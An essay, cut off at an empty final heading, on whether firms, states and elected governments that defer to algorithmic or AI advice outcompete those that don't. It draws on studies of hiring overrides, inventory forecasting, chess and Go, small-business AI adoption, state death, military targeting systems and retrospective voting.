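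People who only partly follow good advice can still get most of its benefit. As with Brook's orders, someone who moves 37 percent of the way towards an exactly right recommendation avoids about 60 percent of the cost of the error. But the pension advice changed how much risk people took without detectably improving their returns for that risk. Two leading AI models also gave substantively different recommendations from identical information, so a saver who decided to always follow AI would still have had to choose between models.

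### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Firms that buy an algorithm often let their staff overrule it. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products while managers monitor them and can intervene, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. Letting managers intervene helps the firm when they have information the algorithms lack and hurts it when they are biased or mistaken.

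Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined this choice at 15 firms that employed people in low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but did not require managers to follow them. Half the workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

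The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and left a better-rated applicant unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. People hired by the tenth of managers who made the fewest exceptions would stay about 15 percent longer than those hired by the tenth who made the most.

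The savings could matter in a business with thin margins. A call centre that keeps 1,000 jobs filled makes 3,650 hires a year if each person stays 100 days, and about 3,170 if each stays 115. If training costs £1,000 a head, the longer stays save about £480,000 a year, or roughly 2 percent of a £25 million wage bill.

The data recorded hires but not offers, so some green applicants whom managers seemed to pass over may have turned down jobs. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the pattern held. Green applicants whom managers passed over for a red applicant and hired later stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicant. In the firms with data on hourly output, the exceptions did not appear to bring in faster workers. Managers might still have useful private knowledge in skilled jobs, or where they work alongside the people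 they hire.

### Buyers who know something the system does not

Ordering stock gives a cleaner test because a retailer can experiment on its own products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with a car parts retailer whose buyers could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. But the buyers did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from.

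This result allows a rough estimate of the growth gap. If Arden, the wholesaler that follows its forecast, let its buyers overrule the forecast and this reduced its £4 million annual profit by 5.77 percent, it would lose about £230,000 a year. With £25 million of capital and half its profits reinvested, it would grow about 0.46 percentage points a year more slowly. A rival growing faster by that amount would need about 475 years to reduce Arden's share of their combined sales from 50 to 10 percent.

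A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops change the sales forecast used by an ordering algorithm. Profitability rose by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the system. The paper's appendix lists 24 merchants and 17,476 products.

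The two experiments differ in where human judgement entered. A merchant may know something relevant to demand, such as that a supplier is about to discontinue a part, but software is better at calculating how many to order given that information. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article on the first experiment, suggests a similar division of labour in which buyers choose the products and the algorithm distributes them among the shops.

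Brook's purchasing director could therefore know things the forecast misses and still be wrong to write the orders herself. If she corrected the forecast and let the software place the orders, Brook might perform better than it did before, and better than Arden.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which people had adjusted a system's figures. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. People were more likely to make a forecast worse when they raised it, while cuts usually helped, especially large ones. A firm could therefore let its buyers lower forecasts freely but ask them for reasons when they raise one.

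A language model can also override advice. In an example from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard ordering formula recommended buying no more of a clothing item because it counted 936 units as already on the way. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, noticed that several shipments were long overdue and concluded that they must have been lost. It counted only 390 units and ordered 210 more. A firm that always followed the formula would have run short, so which advice is better depends on which advisers are available.

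The same is true of local discretion over prices. Columbia Business School describes a lender whose local staff could depart from centrally set prices. The researchers estimated that profits could have been up to 27 percent higher than the staff achieved if head office had used its existing data to set a separate price for each market. The figure was calculated, not measured in a trial, so the real gain could well have been smaller.

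Following advice is sometimes profitable only if rivals follow it too. In the laboratory market of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an algorithm recommended either a high price of 4 or a low price of 1. The low price punished sellers who had undercut the others, and would have lasted about one round if everyone had followed the recommendations. Many participants adopted the algorithm and then overrode it, which prolonged the punishments and lowered prices. Each seller's override also cost the other sellers money and benefited customers.

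### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players get advice that is beyond dispute, which businesses rarely do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one in 2016. Programs that anyone can run at home are now far stronger than any person at either game.

Chess results come quickly and contain little noise. A player rated 50 points above an opponent should score about 57 percent, counting a draw as half a win. If half the games are draws, the formula used earlier for Arden and Brook implies that the better player has a 95 percent chance of being ahead after about 63 games. A busy professional can play that many in a year, while Arden needed 68 years to have the same chance of being ahead.

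Chess players may not consult a program during an ordinary game, so they can follow its advice only by studying it beforehand. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) studied the effect of training with early chess computers, using the fact that these reached some players sooner than others. Players improved by training with the computers even though the machines were much weaker than grandmasters, which suggests that they stood in for human training partners some players lacked. They were an imperfect substitute, because players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes.

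Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose significantly after such programs appeared, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves from around 2017, when a strong program became publicly available. Players improved most in the opening, where they can memorise the program's recommendations, and younger players improved more than older ones.

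These studies measure the quality of moves by their agreement with a program, which is not quite the same as measuring who wins. If both players memorise the same opening, both make better moves but neither gains an advantage. Leading chess players sometimes deliberately choose a slightly inferior opening because an opponent who has memorised the program's first choice may not know how to answer it. The best move against a program can differ from the best move against a tired human, just as the best advice on efficiency can differ from the best advice on survival.

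Players in correspondence chess have days for each move, and the main international competitions allow them to use chess programs. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. When everyone can follow the same superhuman advice, following it gives nobody an advantage, but a player who ignored it would surely lose.

Practically every leading chess and Go player now trains with programs, so nobody can measure how well a talented player would do without them. Most professionals took up the programs instead of dropping out, and newcomers who had grown up with them increased their use further. Go players changed within a few years, while football coaches took decades to accept fourth-down advice, which was much less certain than the programs' advice. A Go player can get the advice almost free, test it the same evening and see from public game records that rivals are using it.

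### What happens to firms that use AI

Studies of small and young firms published later in 2026 found gains that most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had not yet seen. Some gains were very large, but the studies mostly measured AI use rather than deference to AI.

The JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) followed the bank records of about 124,000 small businesses and compared those that paid for AI month after month with those that had only tried it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports that regular users took in about $47,000 more revenue in their first year, about 4 percent of the average regular user's earlier revenue of $1.2 million. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and margins hardly changed.

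Firms at least eight years old had no statistically significant gain in revenue at any point in 18 months. In months 13 to 18, firms aged four to seven were 7.3 percent ahead of the comparison group, and firms under four were 6.1 percent ahead. Chi Mac, one of the report's authors, said that older firms might have established processes that AI does not fit easily, but that the data could not test this explanation.

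Lichtenberg compares older firms with factory owners around 1900 who replaced a steam engine with an electric dynamo and left everything else as it was. Productivity rose substantially only after factories moved to one floor and gave each machine its own motor.

The direction of cause is uncertain in these records. A business that is winning customers has more reason to keep paying for AI, and more money to do so. Some of the $47,000 may therefore have come from growth already under way, in which case AI would account for less than the full 4 percent growth gap.

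Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, had better evidence of causation. They studied a large Chinese online marketplace that built AI into the software its sellers use, for 99 yuan (about $14) a month after a free first month. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, they matched adopters with similar firms and compared changes in sales. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, mainly by increasing orders, and a second statistical method confirmed the result.

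The smallest sellers gained the most in proportion to their size, the opposite of what happened in Kenya. The Chinese system did many tasks itself, such as writing product descriptions and making images, whereas users of the Kenyan adviser had to choose and carry out a plan themselves. Using tools that do routine tasks probably takes less judgement than acting on open-ended advice.

Sellers who did not adopt the system did not necessarily lose their customers. Barwick and colleagues found that AI enlarged the market instead of just shifting sales between adopters and non-adopters. In the product categories where buyers had found it hardest to get good information, existing firms' sales rose and more firms entered. A seller without AI could lose market share there and still be no worse off.

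In a randomised trial of 515 fast-growing startups, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026, *Mapping AI into Production*) found an even larger effect from knowing where to use AI. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the startups received access to leading AI models, credits for using them and technical training. Half also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

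The startups that studied other companies found 44 percent more uses for AI and made 1.9 times as much revenue. The gains were largest among the most successful tenth, and the firms' demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 percent. One startup built a system that classified contracts, checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The case studies showed the startups how other firms worked, which the Indian mill owners had not been able to see, so the trial is strong evidence that firms can adapt by copying others. It provides no evidence that the extra revenue came from deferring to AI's judgement.

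The table converts these results into market shares for two groups that start with equal sales, one with the advantage and one without it.

| Evidence | Sales advantage | Share of the group without it, if the advantage comes once | Years for that share to fall from 50% to 10%, if the advantage recurs every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase Institute, regular AI users | 4% | 49% | 56 |
| Otis and colleagues, stronger owners | 15% | 47% | 16 |
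| Barwick and colleagues, small online sellers | 52% | 40% | 5 |
| *Mapping AI into Production*, startups | 90% | 34% | 3 |

The third column is usually more realistic. A tool that improves a shop's product listings does so once, and next year's sales start from the higher level. The gap would keep widening only if the tool kept improving or the owners reinvested the extra money. Better AI models arrive every few months, but a seller who ignored the earlier ones can subscribe to the latest for the same $14 as everyone else. Unless experience with AI builds on itself, a seller who refuses it for two years and then adopts it may lose little more than the extra sales from those two years.

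The benefits can also take time to appear. American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021 tended to lose productivity at first, but those that survived the early losses grew faster later. Young firms coped better than old ones. A firm with few reserves could follow good advice about AI and fail before seeing the benefits, and an analyst who looked only at the survivors would count the advice as a success.

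These studies measured sales, revenue and productivity. They offer much less evidence on whether firms that refuse AI close, as the strongest version of the selection argument predicts.

### Options that an AI adviser will not recommend

A firm that defers to a commercial AI system takes on values that the developer trained into the system. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, used 20 business dilemmas to test how far these values limit the advice businesses get. Each dilemma has a cautious option that fits developers' published values and another that serves the company's commercial aims. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the problem, or stop until it finds the source.

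Park asked each model every question 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, competition from rivals, and a financial crisis. The crisis version included the warning that "without immediate cost savings, bankruptcy is likely within months." Park then counted how often a pressure changed the majority answer from the cautious option to the other one.

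| Model | Dilemmas where the cautious option won without pressure | Cases where pressure reversed the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training in the developer's values | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| The same model after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Meta's Llama is the most informative case because only the later training differs between its two versions. But that training also taught the model to follow instructions, so values may not explain the whole change. Neither GPT nor Claude ever reversed a majority on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed GPT's majority in 78 percent of cases and Claude's in 11 percent. These figures combine all three pressures, so they do not isolate the effect of competition.

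Park explains the rigidity with relative entropy, the same measure of distance between sets of odds that determined the traders' growth gap. It takes a shift of 0.51 to move a model from recommending the cautious option 90 percent of the time to an even split, and a shift of 1.61 if the model starts at 99 percent. The more strongly a model favors one option, the less likely a firm is to change its recommendation by rewording the question. In the trained Llama model, pressure reversed the recommendation in two of the four dilemmas that needed the smallest shifts and in none of the nine that needed the largest.

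Whether such an adviser helps a firm survive depends on the costs and risks involved. If stopping the food plant costs £200,000 and carrying on brings a 5 percent chance of a £10 million recall, stopping saves £300,000 on average. If the chance is 1 percent, stopping costs £100,000 more on average than it saves. Measured by profit, a model that always recommends stopping gives better advice in the first case and worse advice in the second. A rival that ignored it in the second case would usually earn more, but would occasionally face a recall that could ruin it.

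Park's questions were short and included no such figures, so models might be more flexible when given a company's real accounts. The study also measures only whether a recommendation changes, because nobody knows which option would have earned more. Firms can choose a different developer's model, as the gap between GPT and Claude suggests, or train an open model themselves. Park recommends testing a model before giving it authority and again after every update.

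In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with a stake in decisions such as cutting costs or setting dividends. The model put shareholders first 69 percent of the time before the training and 28 percent afterwards, while the share of the time it put customers first rose from 8 to 42 percent. By Dutta and Radner's argument, a company that took less account of its shareholders and kept more cash might outlast one whose adviser served them perfectly, though an owner might call the trained model's advice worse.

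## Competition between states

A firm that keeps making losses eventually runs out of money, but a badly governed country can survive indefinitely. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz nevertheless argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition shapes states much as it shapes firms, because both must look after themselves without a higher authority to protect them. A state that ignores competitive pressure, for instance by letting a hostile neighbour grow much stronger without arming or finding allies, tends to lose power, territory or independence.

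Waltz did not assume that governments calculate well, and in 2008 he told a conference in his honour that he disliked the word "rationality". John Mearsheimer explained in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz relied on selection instead. On this account, states often ignore the balance of power and suffer for it in the international system. As in Alchian's argument, selection depends on results, whatever the reasoning behind them.

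Waltz also expected surviving states to learn by copying the military methods of the most successful power, so that their weapons and even their strategies would grow alike. The standard example is the copying that followed Prussia's defeat of France in 1871. France soon set up a general staff on the Prussian model, but the United States did so only in 1903 and Britain by 1906, more than thirty years after the war. This was adaptation, because all three states survived and changed their behaviour.

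Waltz remarked that few states die while many firms do, a point his critics have emphasized. If competition rarely eliminates states, they can survive with very different ways of governing. Costa Rica, which abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, and North Korea, which keeps more than a million soldiers in a population of about 26 million, both still exist. The historian Paul Schroeder objected in 1994 that even in Europe's more dangerous centuries, threatened states often hid from a rising power or joined it instead of balancing against it.

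### How often states die

Tanisha Fazal says a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that, by this definition, one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

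Location explains many of these deaths. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. The link between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous". Diplomatic standing mattered too. African and Asian states that had signed trade treaties with Britain or France but hosted no embassies from them were more likely to die than states that hosted such embassies.

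Poland shows that good advice may do little to help a buffer state. Any member of its parliament could block a law, which left the country almost ungovernable. Reformers had long urged Poland to abolish this rule, and the constitution of 1791 did so. Russia, which preferred a weak neighbour, invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what remained of Poland.

Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also counted territorial contenders, which control land and people but lack diplomatic recognition. He found no relationship between a state's strength and its death, and states that won their conflicts did not last longer. According to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, defeat did raise the risk of death, and Lemke's findings fit the idea of a rule-based society of states better than theories like Waltz's.

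After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed and which became law in the United Nations Charter. She also mentions nuclear weapons, which made great powers wary of war, and trade, which let countries obtain resources without seizing them.

The norm gives states slack. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili's example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. In an earlier century, a neighbour might have ended his rule by absorbing the country.

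Lemke disputes the explanation in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of the same book. He studied only the developing world and found that death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for sovereign states. This is hard to explain by a norm, because norms are supposed to govern how sovereign states treat each other. His result casts doubt on the norm as the reason the rate fell worldwide, but not on how low the rate is now.

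States have seized land many times since 1945, but usually in small pieces, according to the description of Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* by the Dickey Center (2026) at Dartmouth College. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a far larger attempt. A state that loses a province in a small seizure can keep the same ministers and advisers.

### When conquest was common

Selection among states was stronger in early modern Europe. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that "war made the state" because rulers built tax offices and administrations to pay for fighting, and those who did this well took over the states of those who did not. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives the usual figures of as many as 500 independent states in 1500 and about 30 in 1900. Works in Progress' *The Entrepreneurial State* reports that, between 800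 and 1850, the average European state with at least one city survived less than a century.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was selection by war. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) matched maps of European borders with records of wars from 1490 to 1790 and concluded that war was crucial to the growth of states. But *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) used data on every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found that small ones thrived throughout. Both could be right, since a few states may grow by war while many small ones survive beside them.

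Marriage also removed states. Castile and Aragon came under one family because Isabella married Ferdinand in 1469, not because either kingdom had failed. *Beyond the Tilly Thesis* calls the Darwinian account anachronistic because rulers treated their lands as family property and mostly fought limited wars, not wars of survival.

Hendrik Spruyt's 1994 book offered another explanation of why territorial states outlasted city leagues such as the Hanse, the association of north German trading towns. He argued that kings could standardise coins and weights and make agreements that bound all their subjects, and therefore preferred to deal with other rulers who could do the same. The Hanse could not promise that every member town would keep a treaty, so it lost standing as well as trade. Spruyt's later *War, Trade, and State Formation* argues that any explanation has to combine war, trade and beliefs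 about legitimate rule.

What helped a state survive could also change. *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues) reports that Europe had about sixty states in 1816 and only about a third of them remained by 1914, after the unification of Italy and Germany. Nationalism then broke up the empires, and the average size of the world's states halved during the twentieth century. An adviser in 1850 could have cited four centuries of evidence for ruling as many peoples as possible, but a ruler who followed that advice might have lost his empire in 1918.

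### How long selection between groups takes

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of small warring societies in New Guinea to estimate how fast competition between groups can spread a useful practice. Between about 2 and 31 percent of local groups disappeared in each 25-year generation. Most members of a defeated group survived, but they scattered and joined other groups. At these rates, they estimated, a practice that helps a group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

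A simplified version of the calculation gives the same range. Suppose a tenth of the groups start with the practice and never die out, a tenth of the groups without it die out each generation, and the surviving groups of both kinds split at the same rate to replace them. The ratio of groups with the practice to groups without it rises by a ninth each generation. It has to rise 81-fold before nine groups in ten have the practice, which takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years. If a fifth of the groups without the practice die out each generation, it takes about 500 years.

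The same method works for states.

| Where and when | Yearly death rate of those without the practice | Years for the practice to spread from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| New Guinea groups | 0.4% to 0.9% | 500 to 1,000 |
| Europe, 1500 to 1900 | 0.7% | 600 |
| Europe, 1816 to 1914 | 1.1% | 400 |
| World, violent deaths, 1816 to 1945 | 0.5% | 800 |
| World, violent deaths, since 1945 | 0.03% | 13,000 |

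The last row counts four deaths in eighty years, among an average of about 150 states: South Vietnam, Kuwait for the seven months that Iraq held it, and Afghanistan and Iraq, whose occupations Fazal classes as violent deaths. Longer lists of states might change the rows for earlier periods. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) identifies 482 sovereign states up to 2016, including many that the usual lists miss, up from 363 in its first version.

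Every row overstates the speed of selection because it assumes that only states without the practice die. A state that died because of its location, as Poland may have, would slow the process. With so few states, chance would also outweigh a small advantage.

New states could change the mix of governments faster than the disappearance of old ones does, as new firms can in an industry. The United Nations began in 1945 with 51 members and now has 193. But most of the newcomers were former colonies or pieces of larger countries, and they often took over the departing rulers' ministries and laws, whether or not these worked well. New members have also become rare. The most recent, South Sudan, joined in 2011.

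### What remains when states do not die

A state that refuses better advice can still fall behind other states. If two economies start at the same size and one grows a percentage point faster each year, the slower one will still produce 44 percent of their combined output after 25 years. The slower state loses influence, but its government may hardly notice within one term of office. Even a very large gap may not bring down a government. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in the South is nearly thirty times that in the North, yet the Kim family has ruled the North since 1948.

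Competition may change governments more by leading those that fall behind to copy their rivals than by eliminating them. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, reformers overthrew the old government in 1868, sent ministers abroad to study foreign institutions, and modelled the navy on Britain's and the army first on France's and then on Germany's. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia. The change took less than forty years, compared with the centuries shown in the table.

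Copying is harder when states hide what works. Japanese visitors could inspect a British shipyard, but an army that gains an advantage from an AI adviser has a strong reason to conceal how much it relies on the system. Rivals may learn that the army bought the system but not how often its officers overruled its advice.

### War at machine speed

War is the strongest example of real pressure to defer to machines, because a slow decision can be fatal within seconds. A missile that skims the sea at a kilometre a second and appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away leaves a ship half a minute to respond. Navies therefore equip ships with defences that can fire automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. An officer decides beforehand whether the ship is in enough danger to allow this.

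Even here, deferring is not always right. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. Its crew accepted the machine's classification and fired, killing both airmen, and might not have done so if they had doubted it. In 1988, however, trusting the computer's data might have saved an Iranian airliner that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

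Drones in Ukraine give clearer evidence of a gain. Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone on the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that letting software steer the last stretch raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. At the middle of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. Units would notice a difference that large within days, and an army that refused the software would soon run short of drones. But the pilot usually still picks the target, so the army defers to the software on steering, not on whom to attack.

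Software that proposes targets takes over more of the judgement. The American military's Maven system combines satellite images and other data and marks possible targets. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the same year Bloomberg reported that an officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. But soldiers in his corps recognised a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time.

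If those accuracy rates applied to every target he approved, he would be right about 25 times an hour and wrong 5 times when working alone. If he accepted everything Maven proposed, he would be right 48 times and wrong 32 times. Maven's advice is therefore better when judged by correct targets per hour, but worse when judged by the share of strikes that hit what they should. These figures illustrate the choice rather than measure actual performance, because officers check Maven's suggestions in practice and image recognition has improved since.

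Human review of a system's advice can become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they deferred to the system almost completely, but Israel's survival did not depend on it. Its enemy in Gaza had no comparable system and no air force, so the pressure to work quickly came from Israel's own demand for targets.

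None of these reports compares the wartime results of armies that defer more with those of armies that defer less. A faster targeting cell may win battles, but the outcome of a war also depends on allies, money, industry and the will to keep fighting. Iraq overran Kuwait within two days in 1990, but a coalition of other countries later drove it out and restored Kuwait's independence.

Speed matters much less for decisions about whether to fight at all, and an error there can do far more harm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide and reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The alarm was indeed false, set off by sunlight reflecting from clouds. If Petrov had followed a rule of always trusting the system, he would have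 warned his superiors of a nuclear attack.

Rival states can also agree to reduce the competitive pressure on each other. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries keep to this, neither falls behind the other by keeping people in charge. But neither can easily inspect the other's command system, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has the same reason to hand these decisions to AI as it would without the agreement.

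## Elections as a test of governments that ignore advice

Elections are the closest political equivalent of firms closing, because they replace the people in charge, although the state continues. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, found that in most even-numbered years between 1960 and 1989, 15 to 40 percent of the American governors who could have run again lost their party's nomination or the election itself.

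Voters mostly see results, such as prices, jobs and hospital queues, and seldom see the decisions behind them. Political scientists use the term retrospective voting for judging a government by how things have gone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Voters can decide and act on polling day, but they have difficulty with sensing, which the paper says can fail when information is distorted or indicators lag behind events.

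### What half a point of growth is worth

Suppose that following better advice adds 0.5 percentage points a year to a country's growth, and that luck makes average growth over a four-year term vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that voters keep a government if growth during its term exceeds the average under governments that ignore the advice.

If following advice adds half a point to annual growth, then by the formula used earlier for Arden and Brook, a government that defers to advice wins 69 percent of its elections and one that does not wins 50 percent. Half a point is a generous assumption, since it would make the economy about 2 percent larger after one term. If the advice added only 0.1 points a year, the deferring government would win 54 percent of its elections.

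Suppose that only one in ten challengers would follow the advice in office. A government that follows the advice lasts about 13 years on average, and one that ignores it lasts 8. Among ten typical new governments, one would last about 13 years and the other nine a total of 72, so governments that follow the advice would hold office about 15 percent of the time.

| Challengers who would defer | Time in office for deferring governments | The same, if voters dismissed every non-deferring government after one term |
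|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 26% |
| 30% | 41% | 58% |
| 50% | 62% | 76% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

The last column assumes that voters have an impossible ability to recognise bad decision-makers, yet this helps less than raising the share of challengers who defer to the advice from 10 to 30 percent. As with firms, the result depends heavily on who the replacements are. In most democracies, party members, donors or party leaders choose the candidates, and they may care little about forecasts. If one of a country's two parties always followed the advice, it would govern about 62 percent of the time.

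### Credit for oil and blame for sharks

The example assumes that voters judge growth against a sensible norm. *Are Voters Rational?* (Wolfers 2002) tested this on state governors, who have little influence over the national economy and none over the world price of oil. A newspaper article summarising the findings, *Oil prices may make US voters swing* (Leigh and Wolfers 2002), drew on every election for governor since the Second World War. Voters did not tend to punish governors for national downturns. But when oil prices rose, governors of oil-producing states became more likely to be re-elected, and governors of manufacturing states that depended on oil became more likely to lose.

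Suppose a jump in the oil price adds 1 point to growth in a producing state and takes 1 point from a manufacturing state. With the figures above, a governor in the oil state who ignores good advice has an 84 percent chance of winning, while a governor in the manufacturing state who follows it has a 31 percent chance.

In *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, Ebeid and Rodden argued that voters understand that growth due to weather or commodity prices reveals little about a governor, so the economy should affect votes less in states where such things drive it. On that view, voters in oil and farming states would be ignoring a poor measure of their governor's performance. That protects governors from blame for bad luck, but it also leaves voters there with less evidence about who governs well.

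A fiercer dispute concerns whether shark attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote when he ran for re-election in November 1916. That July, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and holidaymakers abandoned the coast. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defended their earlier finding that Wilson's vote fell by about 3 percentage points in the four counties that depended on beach tourism. They had used that finding to argue that voters punish leaders for events that no leader controls.

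Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. An attack was associated with an average loss of half a point for the president's party in that county, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also repeated the New Jersey comparison of coastal and inland counties nearly 600 times in states and years without any attack. In 32 percent of cases, the difference was at least as large as in 1916.

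Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks do not test their claim. In 1916 resorts had 75 percent of their rooms empty in high season and people blamed Wilson personally, while a typical attack ruins no one's business and nobody connects it with the president. They also said that coastal counties often vote differently for well-known reasons, and that this does not rule out an effect of the attacks in New Jersey.

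Achen and Bartels's first reply is fair, but their second concedes too much. If coastal counties often swing by 3 points for other reasons, one swing in one state is weak evidence about sharks. Their evidence from droughts and wet spells is broader. Across the twentieth century, voters punished the party in power more often than not after such weather, which would add noise to elections even if the sharks had no effect. Fowler has also disputed a claim that college football results sway voters, and the JOP Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* sets out the case against it.

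### Paying for the flood or preventing it

Disasters also allow a more direct test, because governments can spend money before or after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

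Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If the government raised relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The one-cycle figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13.

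Suppose an adviser tells a president to spend $27 million on preparedness instead of relief. On these estimates, following the advice would prevent about $400 million of damage but lose the president 1,000 votes. The advice is better for public welfare by almost any measure, but following it would hurt the president's chances of staying in office.

Healy and Malhotra checked several explanations. Voters ignored even projects that began and finished within a single presidential term, so the cause was probably not that a later president got the credit. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris or repairing public buildings won none, which suggests that people responded to cheques.

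*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans preferred prevention to relief, even when it meant higher taxes or less spending elsewhere, and said they would reward candidates who supported it. Ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as others. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters never hear about most preparedness spending because news coverage comes after disasters. They also cite research showing that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents want prevention, which may be why politicians don't publicise this spending.

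People in their surveys learned about prevention from the questions, but a real campaign may never mention it. Their findings are therefore compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Voters may want well-prepared governments but be unable to tell whether they have one. If so, publishing an adviser's forecasts would help, because after a flood everyone could see whether the government had ignored a warning.

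Lenders sometimes react faster than voters. In September 2022 the British prime minister, Liz Truss, and her chancellor announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal watchdog, which had offered to prepare one. Investors sold government bonds, and the Bank of England had to intervene within a week. Her own party's MPs forced Truss out after 49 days in office, long before any general election. Few governments have suffered so quickly after setting official advice aside, though the size of the unfunded tax cuts may have alarmed investors more than the missing forecast did.

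### Looking at the state next door

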